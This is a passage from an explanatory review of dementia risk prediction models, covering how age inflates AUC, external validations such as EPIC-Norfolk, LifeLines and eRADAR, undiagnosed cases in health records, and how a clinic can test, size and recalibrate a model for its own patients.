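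Most of the studies came from Europe and North America. None came from a low-income country, and 23 of the 98 pooled tests (24%) came from upper-middle-income countries. Nearly all of those 23 came from one project, the 10/66 study, which covered China and several Latin American and Caribbean countries. The four models with results from both high- and middle-income countries each had a lower c-statistic in the middle-income group, by 0.02 to 0.06, though Stephan and colleagues found none of the differences statistically significant.

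The pooled results cover only discrimination, because the original studies assessed calibration in too many different ways to summarise together. A practice that wants to use a model's percentages therefore needs to look at the individual studies for calibration.

### How much of the AUC comes from age

The DRS does much better among people aged 60–79 than among those aged 80–95. Some of the gap may come from risk factors that matter less in very old age, but the width of the age range also affects the AUC. Suppose the five-year risk of dementia doubles with every five years of age:

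| Age | People | Develop dementia | Do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| 65–69 | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 70–74 | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| 75–79 | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |

A model that used only a person's age band would have an AUC of 0.70. If researchers tested it only on people in their seventies, the AUC would be 0.59, although age would have the same effect on risk.

A formula gives the AUC of age for other populations. It assumes that the ages of people without dementia follow a bell curve and that each year of age multiplies the odds of dementia by the same amount:

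AUC of age alone = Φ(β × σ ÷ √2)

Here β is the natural logarithm of that multiplier, σ is the standard deviation of age, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table shows the formula's results for three European cohorts. The 9% increase comes from a Dutch model discussed below, and a doubling every five years is an increase of about 15% a year. Both rates are within the range that Qian and colleagues found across NACC and three population studies.

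| Cohort | Standard deviation of age | AUC if risk rises 9% a year | AUC if risk doubles every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeLines, aged 65 or older | 4.4 years | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Rotterdam, aged 55 or older | 8.2 years | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| EPIC-Norfolk, all ages | 9.3 years | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Because dementia risk rises steeply with age, an AUC of 0.80 in a broad population may reflect little more than age. At a research centre, recruiters may have enrolled cases and controls of similar ages, as in the ADNI data that Fehr and colleagues used. A model with an AUC of 0.80 in such a sample must rely on some other difference between the groups. But the sample contains little information about how steeply risk rises with age, so in general practice the model could rank people less accurately than age alone would.

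A practice can check this by asking the developer for the AUC of age alone in the same test group, or for the model's AUC within five-year age bands. If neither figure exists, the formula gives a rough value for comparison.

### Twelve models in EPIC-Norfolk

*External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* (Brain, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 25,423 people in the east of England. They had attended a health check at an average age of 59, and 3,377 (13%) developed dementia during up to 30 years of follow-up. The study tested each model at the ages and, where possible, over the follow-up period it was designed for.

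| Model | Ages | Years | Dementia cases | Original c-statistic | EPIC-Norfolk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDE | 39–64 | 20 | 169 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| DRS | 60–79 | 5 | 38 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Framingham Risk Score | 30–74 | 10 | 150 | 0.75–0.79 (cardiovascular disease) | 0.79 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 18 or older | 5 | 28 | 0.61 (stroke) | 0.80 |
| UK Biobank Dementia Risk Score* | 50 or older | 14 | 586 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
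| LIBRA* | 50 or older | 16 | 774 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| BDSI* | 65 or older | 6 | 64 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.63 |

*The cohort lacked at least one input.

Two scores that doctors use for heart disease and stroke did better than most of the dementia models. Brain and colleagues take this as evidence that vascular risk factors predict dementia. Age is a simpler explanation for much of the result, because both scores include it and were tested on nearly the whole cohort, in which age alone could give an AUC of about 0.8.

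LIBRA includes only lifestyle and health factors that people could change, so it leaves out age, which the UK Biobank score includes. In tests covering the same age range over similar periods, LIBRA reached 0.61 and the UK Biobank score reached 0.81. The two scores also differ in other inputs, so age may not explain the whole gap.

Most models discriminated less well in women. The DRS had a c-statistic of 0.83 in men and 0.72 in women, but with only 38 cases in total, the confidence intervals overlap. DemNCD had a c-statistic of 0.42, worse than random ranking. Brain and colleagues point out that the model was missing three inputs and that the follow-up was much longer than in its development data. A result that far below 0.5 can also come from an error in applying a score, so it is weak evidence of how DemNCD would perform in practice.

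Calibration appeared good for the five models that had all their inputs. The calibration slope was 0.97 for the DRS and 0.92 for the Framingham score. CAIDE overestimated risk in women and underestimated it in men at higher risk levels.

The Framingham score predicts cardiovascular disease, which is far more common than dementia was in this cohort (0.7% in ten years). Its original percentages would have been too high for dementia, so Brain and colleagues presumably re-estimated the baseline risk. If they also did this for the other models, the results show that the spread of the predictions was about right, but not that a practice could use the published percentages unchanged.

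### A four-question model in LifeLines

Frentz, Marcolini and colleagues (2025), in *Dementia risk prediction in the general population*, tested a model that a general practitioner could use without any equipment. Researchers had developed it in the Rotterdam Study to predict dementia over ten years from age, a history of stroke, memory complaints and a need for help with finances or medication:

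score = 0.0897 × (age − 71.2) + 0.601 × stroke + 0.268 × memory complaints + 0.380 × need for help

risk = 1 − exp(−0.0614 × exp(score))

A 75-year-old with memory complaints but no stroke or need for help has a score of 0.61 and a predicted risk of about 11%.

The model was tested on 10,007 people aged 65 or older from LifeLines, a general health study in the northern Netherlands. Only 36 reported developing dementia. The c-statistic was 0.62 (interval 0.48 to 0.70), compared with 0.78 in Rotterdam. Much of this drop is explained by the LifeLines participants being close in age. Age alone, weighted by the model's own coefficient, would give 0.61. The other three questions added almost nothing in this test, but 36 cases are too few to show that they never would.

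Calibration looked very poor, with an average predicted risk of 6.3% and an observed rate of 0.4%. Part of the gap arises because the prediction covers ten years and the follow-up was shorter. After an average of 3.3 years, we would expect roughly a third of the predicted cases, or about 2% of participants, but only 0.2% had reported dementia.

Frentz and colleagues suggest that people who developed dementia stopped returning questionnaires. People with dementia may also be unaware of their diagnosis or forget to report it. The study replaced the question about finances and medication with one about difficulty following health advice, which may measure something else. The LifeLines test is therefore poor evidence against the model, and a practice that lowered the model's predicted risks to match LifeLines would probably make them far too low.

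### Models built on general practice records

Developers can avoid questionnaires by using what doctors have already recorded. The DRS came from British general practice records, with separate versions for people aged 60–79 and 80–95. The discrimination of the version for younger patients fell only from 0.84 in development to a pooled 0.79 elsewhere. The version for older patients was little better than chance, even in populations much like the original one. Stephan and colleagues suggest that doctors look for early signs of decline in people over 80 instead of estimating their long-term risk.

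DemRisk is a newer attempt at the same problem, also with a separate model for each age group. 2 Minute Medicine's *Using the demrisk prediction model to indentify individuals at high risk* reports that the developers used records from 383 general practices. They trained the model for ages 60–79 on 616,366 patients and tested it on 419,126. They trained the model for ages 80–89 on 175,131 and tested it on 118,717. Even the smallest of these groups is more than twice the size of NACC. However, a large sample can't supply information that doctors didn't record, such as a memory score.

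Researchers can also use records to test a model in many places at once. In 2022, John and colleagues tested three models on seven databases from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, in work that the meta-analysis includes. RxDx, which uses diagnoses and prescriptions, had an average c-statistic of 0.74, and the Nori-ADRD score averaged 0.66. In 2024 they tested their own model, developed on US records, on more than three million people in four other databases.

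Such studies are a strong test of whether a model still works across different coding systems and ways of organising care, but a weaker test of whether it detects dementia, because the outcome in every database is a recorded diagnosis.

### eRADAR in two health systems

The eRADAR score is meant to identify patients whose dementia doctors have missed. It uses 31 items from a patient's records over the previous two years, including diagnoses, medications, weight, blood pressure and hospital visits. Its developers trained it on Adult Changes in Thought (ACT), a research cohort of members of Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US insurer that also provides medical care. Researchers examined ACT participants for dementia every two years, so the developers knew which participants had dementia that their own doctors had not recorded.

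eRADAR is the closest comparison for a centre-trained model because it was developed on research volunteers and then tested on ordinary patients. But ACT differs from an Alzheimer's research centre because it followed members of one health plan and did not recruit people from memory clinics. *External Validation of the eRADAR Risk Score for Detecting Undiagnosed Dementia* (Coley, Smith and colleagues, 2023) tested the score on Kaiser's wider membership and on primary care patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), excluding anyone with a recorded diagnosis of dementia, MCI or memory loss.

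| | ACT (internal test) | Kaiser | UCSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,707 visits | 129,315 patients | 13,444 patients |
| Average age | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| Outcome | Dementia found by examination | New diagnosis within a year | New diagnosis within a year |
| Cases per 1,000 people a year | 15 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity when flagging the top tenth | 36% | 54% | 44% |

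The average age for ACT covers the whole cohort, including the visits used for training.

The AUC remained good, and it was similar before and after a national change in diagnostic codes and across the larger ethnic groups. The consistency across ethnic groups matters because 90% of ACT participants were white. If risk doubles with every five years of age, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 in both health systems, so the other items probably added between 0.03 and 0.08.

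Few flagged patients received a diagnosis. Among the highest-scoring tenth of patients, about 5 in 100 were diagnosed at Kaiser (4.3 times the average there) and about 2 in 100 at UCSF (4.4 times the average there).

The predictions could not have been well calibrated in both health systems, a problem the AUC doesn't measure. The predicted risks were almost identical, with a median of 1.0% in both places, but the rate of new diagnoses at Kaiser was 2.4 times that at UCSF. The patients had the same average age, so a real difference in disease is unlikely to explain the gap. It probably arose because Kaiser pays for its members' care elsewhere and has records of those diagnoses, while UCSF mostly has records of its own.

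Barnes, Benjamin and Boscardin (2026), in *Development and validation of machine learning models to predict risk*, applied eRADAR to insurance claims for 8.4 million older Americans. Discrimination was 0.77 with the original weights and 0.80 after they refitted them to the claims. Adding new inputs raised it by less than 0.01. They then tested their best claims-based model on 29,983 patients in a national primary care network, where discrimination was 0.75 on health records and 0.76 on claims.

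Both datasets included only people enrolled for three full years, so they left out patients who died in the year the model was meant to detect their dementia. A practice can't exclude those patients in advance. Barnes and Benjamin co-founded a company whose parent sells versions of these algorithms. However, Boscardin, who has no such interest, supervised the analyses.

### When the records miss half the cases

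The main problem with dementia diagnoses in medical records is missing cases. Coley and colleagues cite estimates that only about half of Americans with dementia have a diagnosis. In the United Kingdom, about two thirds eventually received one, according to *Identifying undetected dementia in UK primary care patients* (Ford, Rooney and colleagues, 2019). Recorded diagnoses are mostly reliable. *The validity of dementia diagnoses in routinely collected electronic health records* (McGuinness, Warren‐Gash and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 14 British studies, 13 of which had checked individual diagnoses against another source and found high validity.

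Recorded rates give an idea of its size. LifeLines participants reported about 0.6 new cases per 1,000 people a year over the first 3.3 years. In EPIC-Norfolk, the rate among people aged 65 or older was about 1.3 over the first six years. Kaiser recorded a rate of 11.1. Its patients were about four years older than those in LifeLines, but that would explain less than a doubling of risk. The volunteers' better health may explain some of the remaining gap, but hardly all of it.

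Missed diagnoses lower the measured AUC only slightly if doctors miss cases at random. Suppose 5% of patients have dementia, half of them are undiagnosed, and a model's true AUC is 0.80. The undiagnosed cases make up only 2.6% of the patients counted as free of dementia, so the measured AUC would be 0.974 × 0.80 + 0.026 × 0.50, or 0.79. A good AUC in health records therefore does not show that the records are complete. Positive predictive value and the observed risk, however, would fall by half, as in the earlier example of dementia codes.

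Doctors don't miss cases at random, though, and this affects training as well as testing. Let c(x) be the probability that someone with dementia and features x has a diagnosis. If false diagnoses are rare:

risk of a recorded diagnosis given x = risk of dementia given x × c(x)

A model trained on medical records learns the rate of diagnosed dementia, which is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases that doctors diagnose. Suppose dementia affects 10% of patients who see a doctor often and 10% of those who rarely do, but doctors have diagnosed 70% of the cases in the first group and 30% in the second. The recorded rates are then 7% and 3%, so the model learns that frequent visitors have more than twice the risk, although the true risk is the same in both groups. It will tend to underestimate risk in the people whose dementia doctors already miss, and these low estimates will count as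 correct when the model is tested on the same records.

Selective diagnosis therefore biases health records in the same way that selective enrolment, r(x), biases research cohorts. Correcting the baseline risk removes the error only if c(x) is the same for everyone. It may be low for patients who speak another language, live alone or have little schooling, and research centres often fail to enrol these same people.

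Undiagnosed dementia also makes it hard to distinguish prediction from detection. If a patient is first diagnosed a year after the prediction, the disease was probably already present when the prediction was made. A record-based model meant to predict dementia over the next few years may therefore owe part of its accuracy to signs of existing dementia that doctors had not yet diagnosed.

eRADAR's developers avoided the problem in training, because ACT examined its participants whether or not their doctors suspected dementia. Coley and colleagues could not avoid it in testing, since the two health systems don't examine everyone. They assumed that a patient diagnosed within a year had undiagnosed dementia at the start. This is reasonable for those patients, but it counts everyone who was still undiagnosed a year later as free of dementia.

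### Trials in working practices

A trial of eRADAR gives some idea of why diagnoses are missing. In *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care*, Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025) identified 4,688 patients at Kaiser and UCSF with eRADAR scores in about the top 15%. They randomly assigned the patients' doctors to usual care or to a programme that offered these patients a "brain health" visit, which included the MoCA and questions about mood and everyday tasks.

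| | Kaiser | UCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the visit, of those invited | 29% | 31% |
| Possible dementia, of those assessed | 17% | 21% |
| Results consistent with MCI, of those assessed | 32% | 31% |

These rates of possible dementia are several times the 2–5% of high scorers who were diagnosed within a year in the earlier test. The figures are not directly comparable, because a low MoCA score is not a diagnosis and people worried about their memory may have been more willing to attend. Even so, the difference suggests that the earlier test missed many true cases and so underestimated eRADAR's positive predictive value.

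The trial also had a selection problem, because completion rates were 52–74% lower among older patients than younger ones, and among Black, Asian and Spanish-speaking patients than white patients. Even a model that flags patients equally well in every group can therefore lead to fewer diagnoses in these ones. The preliminary results don't compare the two arms of the trial, so they can't show whether the programme increased diagnoses or helped patients.

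*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) compares the arms of a trial that randomised nine clinics in low-income neighbourhoods of Indianapolis. Some clinics used a "passive digital marker", a machine learning model that calculates risk from existing health records and messages the doctor if the risk is high. Others combined the model with a ten-question survey that patients could complete online in under three minutes. The trial counted a code for either dementia or MCI as a new diagnosis.

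| Clinics | Patients | New diagnosis within a year | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 1,724 | 12.4% | |
| Model alone | 1,300 | 10.3% | 0.84 (0.63–1.11) |
| Model and survey | 2,301 | 15.4% | 1.31 (1.05–1.64) |

The model alone did not increase diagnoses. With the survey added, the odds of a diagnosis rose by 31%, though only 21% of patients completed the survey. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the survey made doctors trust the model more. Differences between clinics could also explain the rise, since each arm had only three clinics. No clinic used the survey alone, so the trial can't show whether the model contributed anything. The additional diagnoses may not all have been correct, and the trial included no independent examinations to check them.

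The published counts allow a rough check of the model's accuracy. In the combined arm, 1,825 patients did not complete the survey. The model flagged 663 of them, and 159 of those (24%) received a diagnosis, compared with 131 of the 1,162 it did not flag (11%). Measured against recorded diagnoses, the model's sensitivity was 55% and its specificity was 67%.

An earlier study had reported a sensitivity and specificity of 76% and 80%. Undiagnosed cases could partly explain the shortfall in specificity. The trial report also gives the model an overall accuracy of 85% alongside those earlier figures, which is impossible because overall accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity.

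The usual-care clinics in Indianapolis recorded a new diagnosis in 12.4% of patients in a year, about eleven times the rate at Kaiser. The Indianapolis figure includes MCI, and the patients there were poorer, but a gap that large also reflects how readily each system looks for and records cognitive problems. A practice should therefore not use another health system's recorded rate to correct a model's predictions.

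### Language models that read clinical notes

Doctors' notes may mention a missed appointment or a relative's worry long before anyone records a diagnosis code for dementia. In *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a small open language model, LLaMA 3 8B, to look for such signs in 3,338 notes from Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston. Several copies of the model worked together on separate tasks without human help. Researchers had labelled the notes by reviewing patients' charts rather than relying on billing codes.

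The notes came from only 200 patients, about 17 each, so the test provides less evidence about variation between patients than it would if each note came from a different patient. Mass General Brigham's announcement of the final study, *Autonomous AI agents detect early signs of cognitive decline*, includes a warning that the field must "stop hiding these calibration challenges". No published test appears to have used primary care notes in which cognitive problems were as rare as they are in an ordinary practice.

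A language model can find a concern that someone wrote down and nobody followed up, but it can't find one that nobody mentioned, and a larger test wouldn't change that. Patients who rarely visit, or whose appointments are too short to discuss memory, will have the least in their notes.

### Local records compared with research cohorts

A health system that trains a model on its own records includes many people whom research centres turn away or never reach, and uses inputs that will be available when doctors apply the model. But Coley and colleagues required enough recent visits to calculate a score, and the Indianapolis trial required three years of records, so these studies left out new patients and people who avoid doctors.

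Primary care records contain less information about each person than research centres collect, and rarely include education, APOE status or a full set of cognitive tests. When Kannenieks and colleagues removed test scores and clinicians' ratings from their NACC model, it became much worse at recognising MCI.

Some health systems have brief cognitive test scores that supply a little of the missing information. In *Development and validation of an electronic health record 3‐year risk model*, Hanson, Crain and colleagues (2025) built versions of a primary care model with and without the Mini-Cog, a brief memory and clock-drawing test, but only a subgroup of patients had a score. If doctors test mainly patients who worry them, having a score is itself a sign of suspected dementia, and a model that relies on that sign will work differently in a practice that tests everyone.

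| | Research centre | Local records |
|---|---|---|
| Who is included | People who agreed to take part and met the entry rules | Patients with enough recorded care |
| Diagnosis | Specialists examine everyone | Doctors investigate some patients and miss many cases |
| Cognitive tests | Detailed and consistent | Brief, irregular or absent |
| Main distortion | Who enrolled | Who received a diagnosis |

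eRADAR combines parts of both approaches, with outcomes from research examinations and inputs from ordinary records. This is a more promising use of a research cohort than training on scans and tests that a practice doesn't have. NACC could support something similar if its centres linked participants to their medical records, but the participants would still be people who chose to enrol. The developers of such a model would need to examine a sample of ordinary patients, including some with low scores, to find out whether it works for those who didn't.

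## Testing and correcting a model for one clinic

A clinic considering a centre-trained model needs to test it on its own patients, then decide whether to use it unchanged, correct it or reject it. The examples below concern a group of general practices deciding which patients to invite for a memory assessment. Their patients are 65 or older, and 5% have dementia.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to run such a test. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a report on a prediction model should contain. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 questions for judging how well developers built a model and whether bias has distorted its test results. A study can score highly on a tool that measures completeness of reporting, such as *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*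 (2025), and still be a poor test of the model.

### Define the patients, the moment and the decision

Before anyone sees a prediction, the practices should decide which patients the model is for, when it will run and what a doctor will do with the result. Dementia is much more common among people aged 65 or older who mention a memory problem than among everyone of that age, so a model's measured performance in one group doesn't carry over to the other.

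A model can use only the information available when it runs. If it runs when a patient books a routine check-up, it can't use a MoCA score that a nurse will record a month later. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts deaths after surgery. If doctors want the prediction before they operate, the model can't include anything measured during the operation.

The decision determines the threshold. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, advise discussing the threshold with clinicians and patient groups, who can weigh the harm of a missed case against that of an unnecessary assessment. If the practices choose 10%, they should fix this figure before the test, because a threshold chosen for its good results in the test will usually do less well on later patients.

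### Confirm that every input exists

A quick check is to try running the model on the records of 100 recent patients. The practices can count how many patients have each input and note when and how staff recorded it. This may end the project early if the model needs a brain scan, a spinal-fluid result or APOE status. Other inputs may have the same name but a different meaning, as memory complaints did at the Pittsburgh centre and in the nearby towns.

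Practices should handle missing values the same way in the test as in later use. If the software can't make a prediction without an MMSE score, they should report how many patients it couldn't assess, since leaving them out would make the model look more accurate than it is.

The model must also stay the same throughout the test. Before AdaptAD's single external test, Lepcha and colleagues locked the model with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. A clinic can at least ask the developer for a version number and a promise not to update the software during the test.

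### Enrol consecutive patients and examine some whom the model clears

The practices should include every consecutive eligible patient from a chosen start date. If staff choose whom to include, they may leave out people who are deaf, speak another language or seem too confused. The test will then have the same kind of selection bias that made it necessary.

While the model is being tested, neither the doctors nor the clinicians who make the diagnoses should know its predictions. Moons and colleagues also ask whether assessors knew the model's inputs. This is hard to avoid with dementia because the diagnosis depends on cognitive tests, but the practices can come close to avoiding it by using different tests in the assessment from those the model uses.

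Examining only the patients whom the model flags is less expensive than examining everyone, but it causes verification bias, an error that arises when a patient's chance of a definitive diagnosis depends on the result of the test under study. Suppose the practices have 2,000 patients, of whom 100 have dementia, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 270 people, of whom 80 have dementia, and does not flag the other 1,730, of whom 20 have dementia.

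| Who has an examination | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 patients | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1,710 of 1,900 (90%) |
| Only the 270 flagged patients | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 190 (0%) |
| Flagged patients and a random fifth of the others | 80 of 84 (95%) | 342 of 532 (64%) |
| The same, counting each cleared patient five times | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1,710 of 1,900 (90%) |

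The last row corrects for this by weighting each examined patient by the inverse of their chance of being examined, so a patient from the random fifth counts as five. With these weights, the practices need 616 examinations instead of 2,000. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* reports that unweighted performance estimates were also biased in studies that combine people who developed a disease with a matched sample of those who didn't.

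Examining only a random fifth of the cleared patients makes the estimate of sensitivity less precise. That fifth would contain about four missed cases, so the true number among all cleared patients could be anywhere from about 5 to 51, and sensitivity could be as low as 61% or as high as 94%. Examining a larger share of the patients just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely, makes the estimate more precise, provided each patient's weight reflects the share examined in that group.

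The sample must also be random. Suppose doctors instead chose 100 cleared patients who worried them and found 15 of the 20 missed cases. Counting each of these patients 17.3 times (1,730 ÷ 100) would give an estimated 260 missed cases and a sensitivity of 24%. If doctors have already done the examinations, analysts can use the records to estimate each patient's chance of having been examined. *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* did this for hospital admissions whose true result was unknown. The method works only if the records contain whatever led doctors to examine a patient.

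Some people in the random sample will refuse to take part, and those with dementia may be more likely to refuse. In the eRADAR trial, fewer than a third of invited patients completed a visit. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Arruda, Chervet and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighting can give wrong estimates when results are missing for reasons related to the result itself. In its reanalysis of a coronavirus antibody survey in Munich, weighting gave an infection rate of 6.7% in one round, while a model that also represented how results went missing gave 6.0%.

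The practices can check how much refusals might affect the estimate of sensitivity. Suppose 100 of the 346 cleared patients in the random sample don't attend, and three of the 246 who attend have dementia. Sensitivity is 80% if one of the absentees has dementia and 67% if five do. Home visits and telephone interviews with relatives would narrow this range.

A test of a model that predicts progression has to follow patients for the whole prediction period, and some will die before anyone can tell whether they had developed dementia. Arruda and colleagues simulated this problem with data modelled on the Framingham Heart Study and found that a method that ignored it gave biased estimates of the rates of dementia and death.

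### What to report

The first measure is the model's AUC, alongside the AUC of age alone in the same patients. The second is the observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of cases found divided by the number the model predicted (the sum of all the patients' predicted risks). If the predicted risks add up to 160 and clinicians find 100 cases, the ratio is 0.63, so the predictions are too high overall.

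The calibration slope comes from a logistic regression on the test patients:

log odds of dementia = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

The slope is b, and a value well below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. A clinic needs both the ratio and the slope. Riley and colleagues tested a model for deaths within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The observed-to-expected ratio was an almost perfect 1.01, but the slope was 0.72. Predicted risks were accurate up to about 15% and too high above 20%.

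That model could still help a doctor who acts at a risk of 10%, but it could mislead one who acts at 30%. A calibration curve shows such problems by plotting observed against predicted risk across the whole range. Riley and colleagues recommend a smooth curve over plotting one point per group of patients. Grouping can hide errors within the groups, and researchers can choose groups that make the model look better than it is.

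Collins and colleagues ask for results with confidence intervals for important groups of patients. For dementia, these should include groups that research centres under-recruit, such as people with little schooling, another main language, depression or a previous stroke. The estimates will be rough. If a group includes 20 of the 100 cases and the model finds 18, its sensitivity in that group could be anything from 70% to 97%.

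#### Net benefit

Net benefit is a single figure for whether acting on the model does more good than harm. The formula, as given in *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk*, a study of low blood sodium, is:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the threshold. The last factor converts false alarms into the equivalent number of missed cases. At a threshold of 10%, this factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, so nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one case. The table compares the model with other policies for the 2,000 patients. The brief memory test is hypothetical, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 93%.

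| Policy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assess everyone | 100 | 1,900 | −0.056 |
| Brief memory test | 70 | 133 | 0.028 |
| Model | 80 | 190 | 0.029 |

Using the model is as useful as finding 29 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. That is far better than assessing everyone or nobody, but only about two cases per 1,000 better than the brief test, which may be cheaper.

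Rearranging the formula shows that net benefit is above zero exactly when the positive predictive value is above the threshold. If 16% of flagged patients have dementia, as in the earlier example with milder cases and less healthy controls, a doctor who would act only at a risk of 20% or more would do better to ignore the model. The calculation needs diagnoses only for flagged patients, so verification bias doesn't affect it.

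A model's large advantage over assessing everyone can mean little when a condition is rare. *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for in-hospital mortality*, a study of patients with chronic lung disease, reports that a model's net benefit was 0.149 higher than that of treating everyone at a threshold of 15%. The published error scores imply that about 2.6% of patients died, so treating everyone has a net benefit of about −0.146. The model's net benefit was only about 0.003.

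### How many patients a test needs

At 5% prevalence, 600 patients include about 30 people with dementia. If the model finds 27 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%, so the model might miss as few as one case in thirty or as many as one in four. The table compares this with a test of 2,000 patients, assuming clinicians examine everyone.

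| Result of the test | 600 patients, 30 cases | 2,000 patients, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 90% | 74–97% | 83–94% |
| AUC of 0.80 | 0.72–0.88 | 0.76–0.84 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio of 1 | 0.71–1.42 | 0.83–1.21 |

A minimum of 100 cases is an established rule of thumb. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 cases and ideally 200 or more. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, later found that simulation-based calculations were more reliable than such rules. Riley and colleagues now treat the rules as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and how widely its predictions vary.

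Their worked example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Estimating its AUC precisely required 347 patients, its observed-to-expected ratio 423, and its calibration slope 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate. They also simulated 100 tests of 100 patients each, with perfectly calibrated predictions. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests. A clinic that ran only one such test could easily have concluded that the predictions were badly calibrated.

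For a threshold-based measure such as sensitivity, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give a formula that a clinic can use directly:

patients needed = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (standard error² × prevalence)

The standard error is the desired width of the confidence interval divided by 3.92. Whittle and colleagues suggest a width of no more than 0.1, or 10 percentage points. With an expected sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 5%, this requires about 2,770 patients, including 138 with dementia. If the expected sensitivity is 80%, the number rises to about 4,920. Measuring specificity requires far fewer patients, about 150 for an expected specificity of 90%, because nearly everyone is free of dementia.

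A memory clinic where 40% of patients have dementia would have 100 cases after only 250 patients. A single general practice may not have 2,000 patients in the right age group, so several would need to pool their results. If 5% of patients will lack an input or a diagnosis, the practices should recruit about 2,110 to end up with 2,000 complete records. The free software package pmvalsampsize does these sample size calculations, and *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* extends them to estimate how much net benefit a clinic could expect to gain from testing the model on a given number of patients.

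### Corrections, from the smallest to the largest

If the test shows that the predictions are wrong, the practices should start with the smallest correction that could fix the problem, because larger ones need more data.

| Correction | What it can repair | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the intercept | Risks that are too high or too low for everyone | A reliable local prevalence, or about 100 verified cases |
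| Adjust the intercept and slope | Risks that are also too extreme or too similar | Usually several hundred verified cases |
| Refit the model | Inputs that have a different relation to dementia locally | Many verified cases for each input |
| Retrain on local data | Missing inputs, an unsuitable outcome or the wrong kind of patient | Usually thousands of patients with verified diagnoses |

#### Adjusting the intercept and slope

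Adjusting the intercept adds the same constant to everyone's log odds. The prevalence correction described earlier does this without any local diagnoses. If local diagnoses are available, software can find the constant that makes the predicted number of cases equal the observed number. The model in the low-sodium study needed this adjustment because its developers trained it on one case for every four controls, whereas only about 0.11% of the population had the condition.

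Adjusting the slope as well means replacing each prediction with the result of the calibration regression. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.72, a predicted risk of 70% becomes 53%, and one of 5% becomes 7%. If the confidence interval for the slope includes 1, adjusting only the intercept is safer, because a slope estimated from few cases may make the predictions worse.

Neither correction changes how the model ranks patients, as long as the slope is positive. In the lung disease study, the AUC was 0.817 both before and after researchers adjusted the intercept and slope. If a model gives depressed patients higher risks than patients with mild dementia, it will still do so after correction.

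Fitting a separate intercept for one group can change how its members rank against people in other groups. This would correct the bias described earlier, which arose because healthy people with a family history were more likely to volunteer, but it requires enough verified cases in each group.

#### Refitting and retraining

Refitting keeps the model's inputs and estimates their effects again from local patients. With 100 cases and 20 inputs, there are only five cases for each effect, so chance would strongly influence the estimates. A common compromise is to keep the original score as one input and add one or two inputs whose effects appear wrong in the test, such as depression. The gain from refitting may be small even with plenty of data, as it was when Barnes and colleagues refitted eRADAR to insurance claims.

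Retraining discards the original model and lets developers choose new inputs and a new outcome. It suits a large health system better than a single clinic. Retraining on recorded diagnoses would replace bias from research recruitment with bias from missed diagnoses, so the patients whose data are used need to be examined for dementia.

A corrected model needs a further test because its predictions will fit the patients used to correct it better than they fit new ones, and the difference grows with the size of the correction. The practices can use cross-validation or test the model on the next group of patients. After that, comparing observed with expected cases each year would show whether the patients or the coding of their records had changed.

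### Estimating local performance without local diagnoses

A clinic may know its patients' ages, schooling and test scores long before it can verify their diagnoses. It can then ask how the model would have performed in the research cohort if the cohort had looked more like its own patients. The usual method is reweighting. *Standardizing to specific target populations in distributed networks and multisite pharmacoepidemiologic studies* describes how to calculate the weights:

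1. Combine the research participants and the clinic's patients in one dataset, with a label for where each person came from.
2. Use logistic regression or machine learning to estimate each person's probability of coming from the clinic, given their features.
3. Give each research participant a weight equal to that probability divided by the probability of coming from the cohort.
4. Recalculate the model's performance in the cohort with these weights.

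Each participant's weight is their odds of belonging to the target population. These odds are estimated with the same kind of regression that propensity matching uses, but every participant stays in the analysis.

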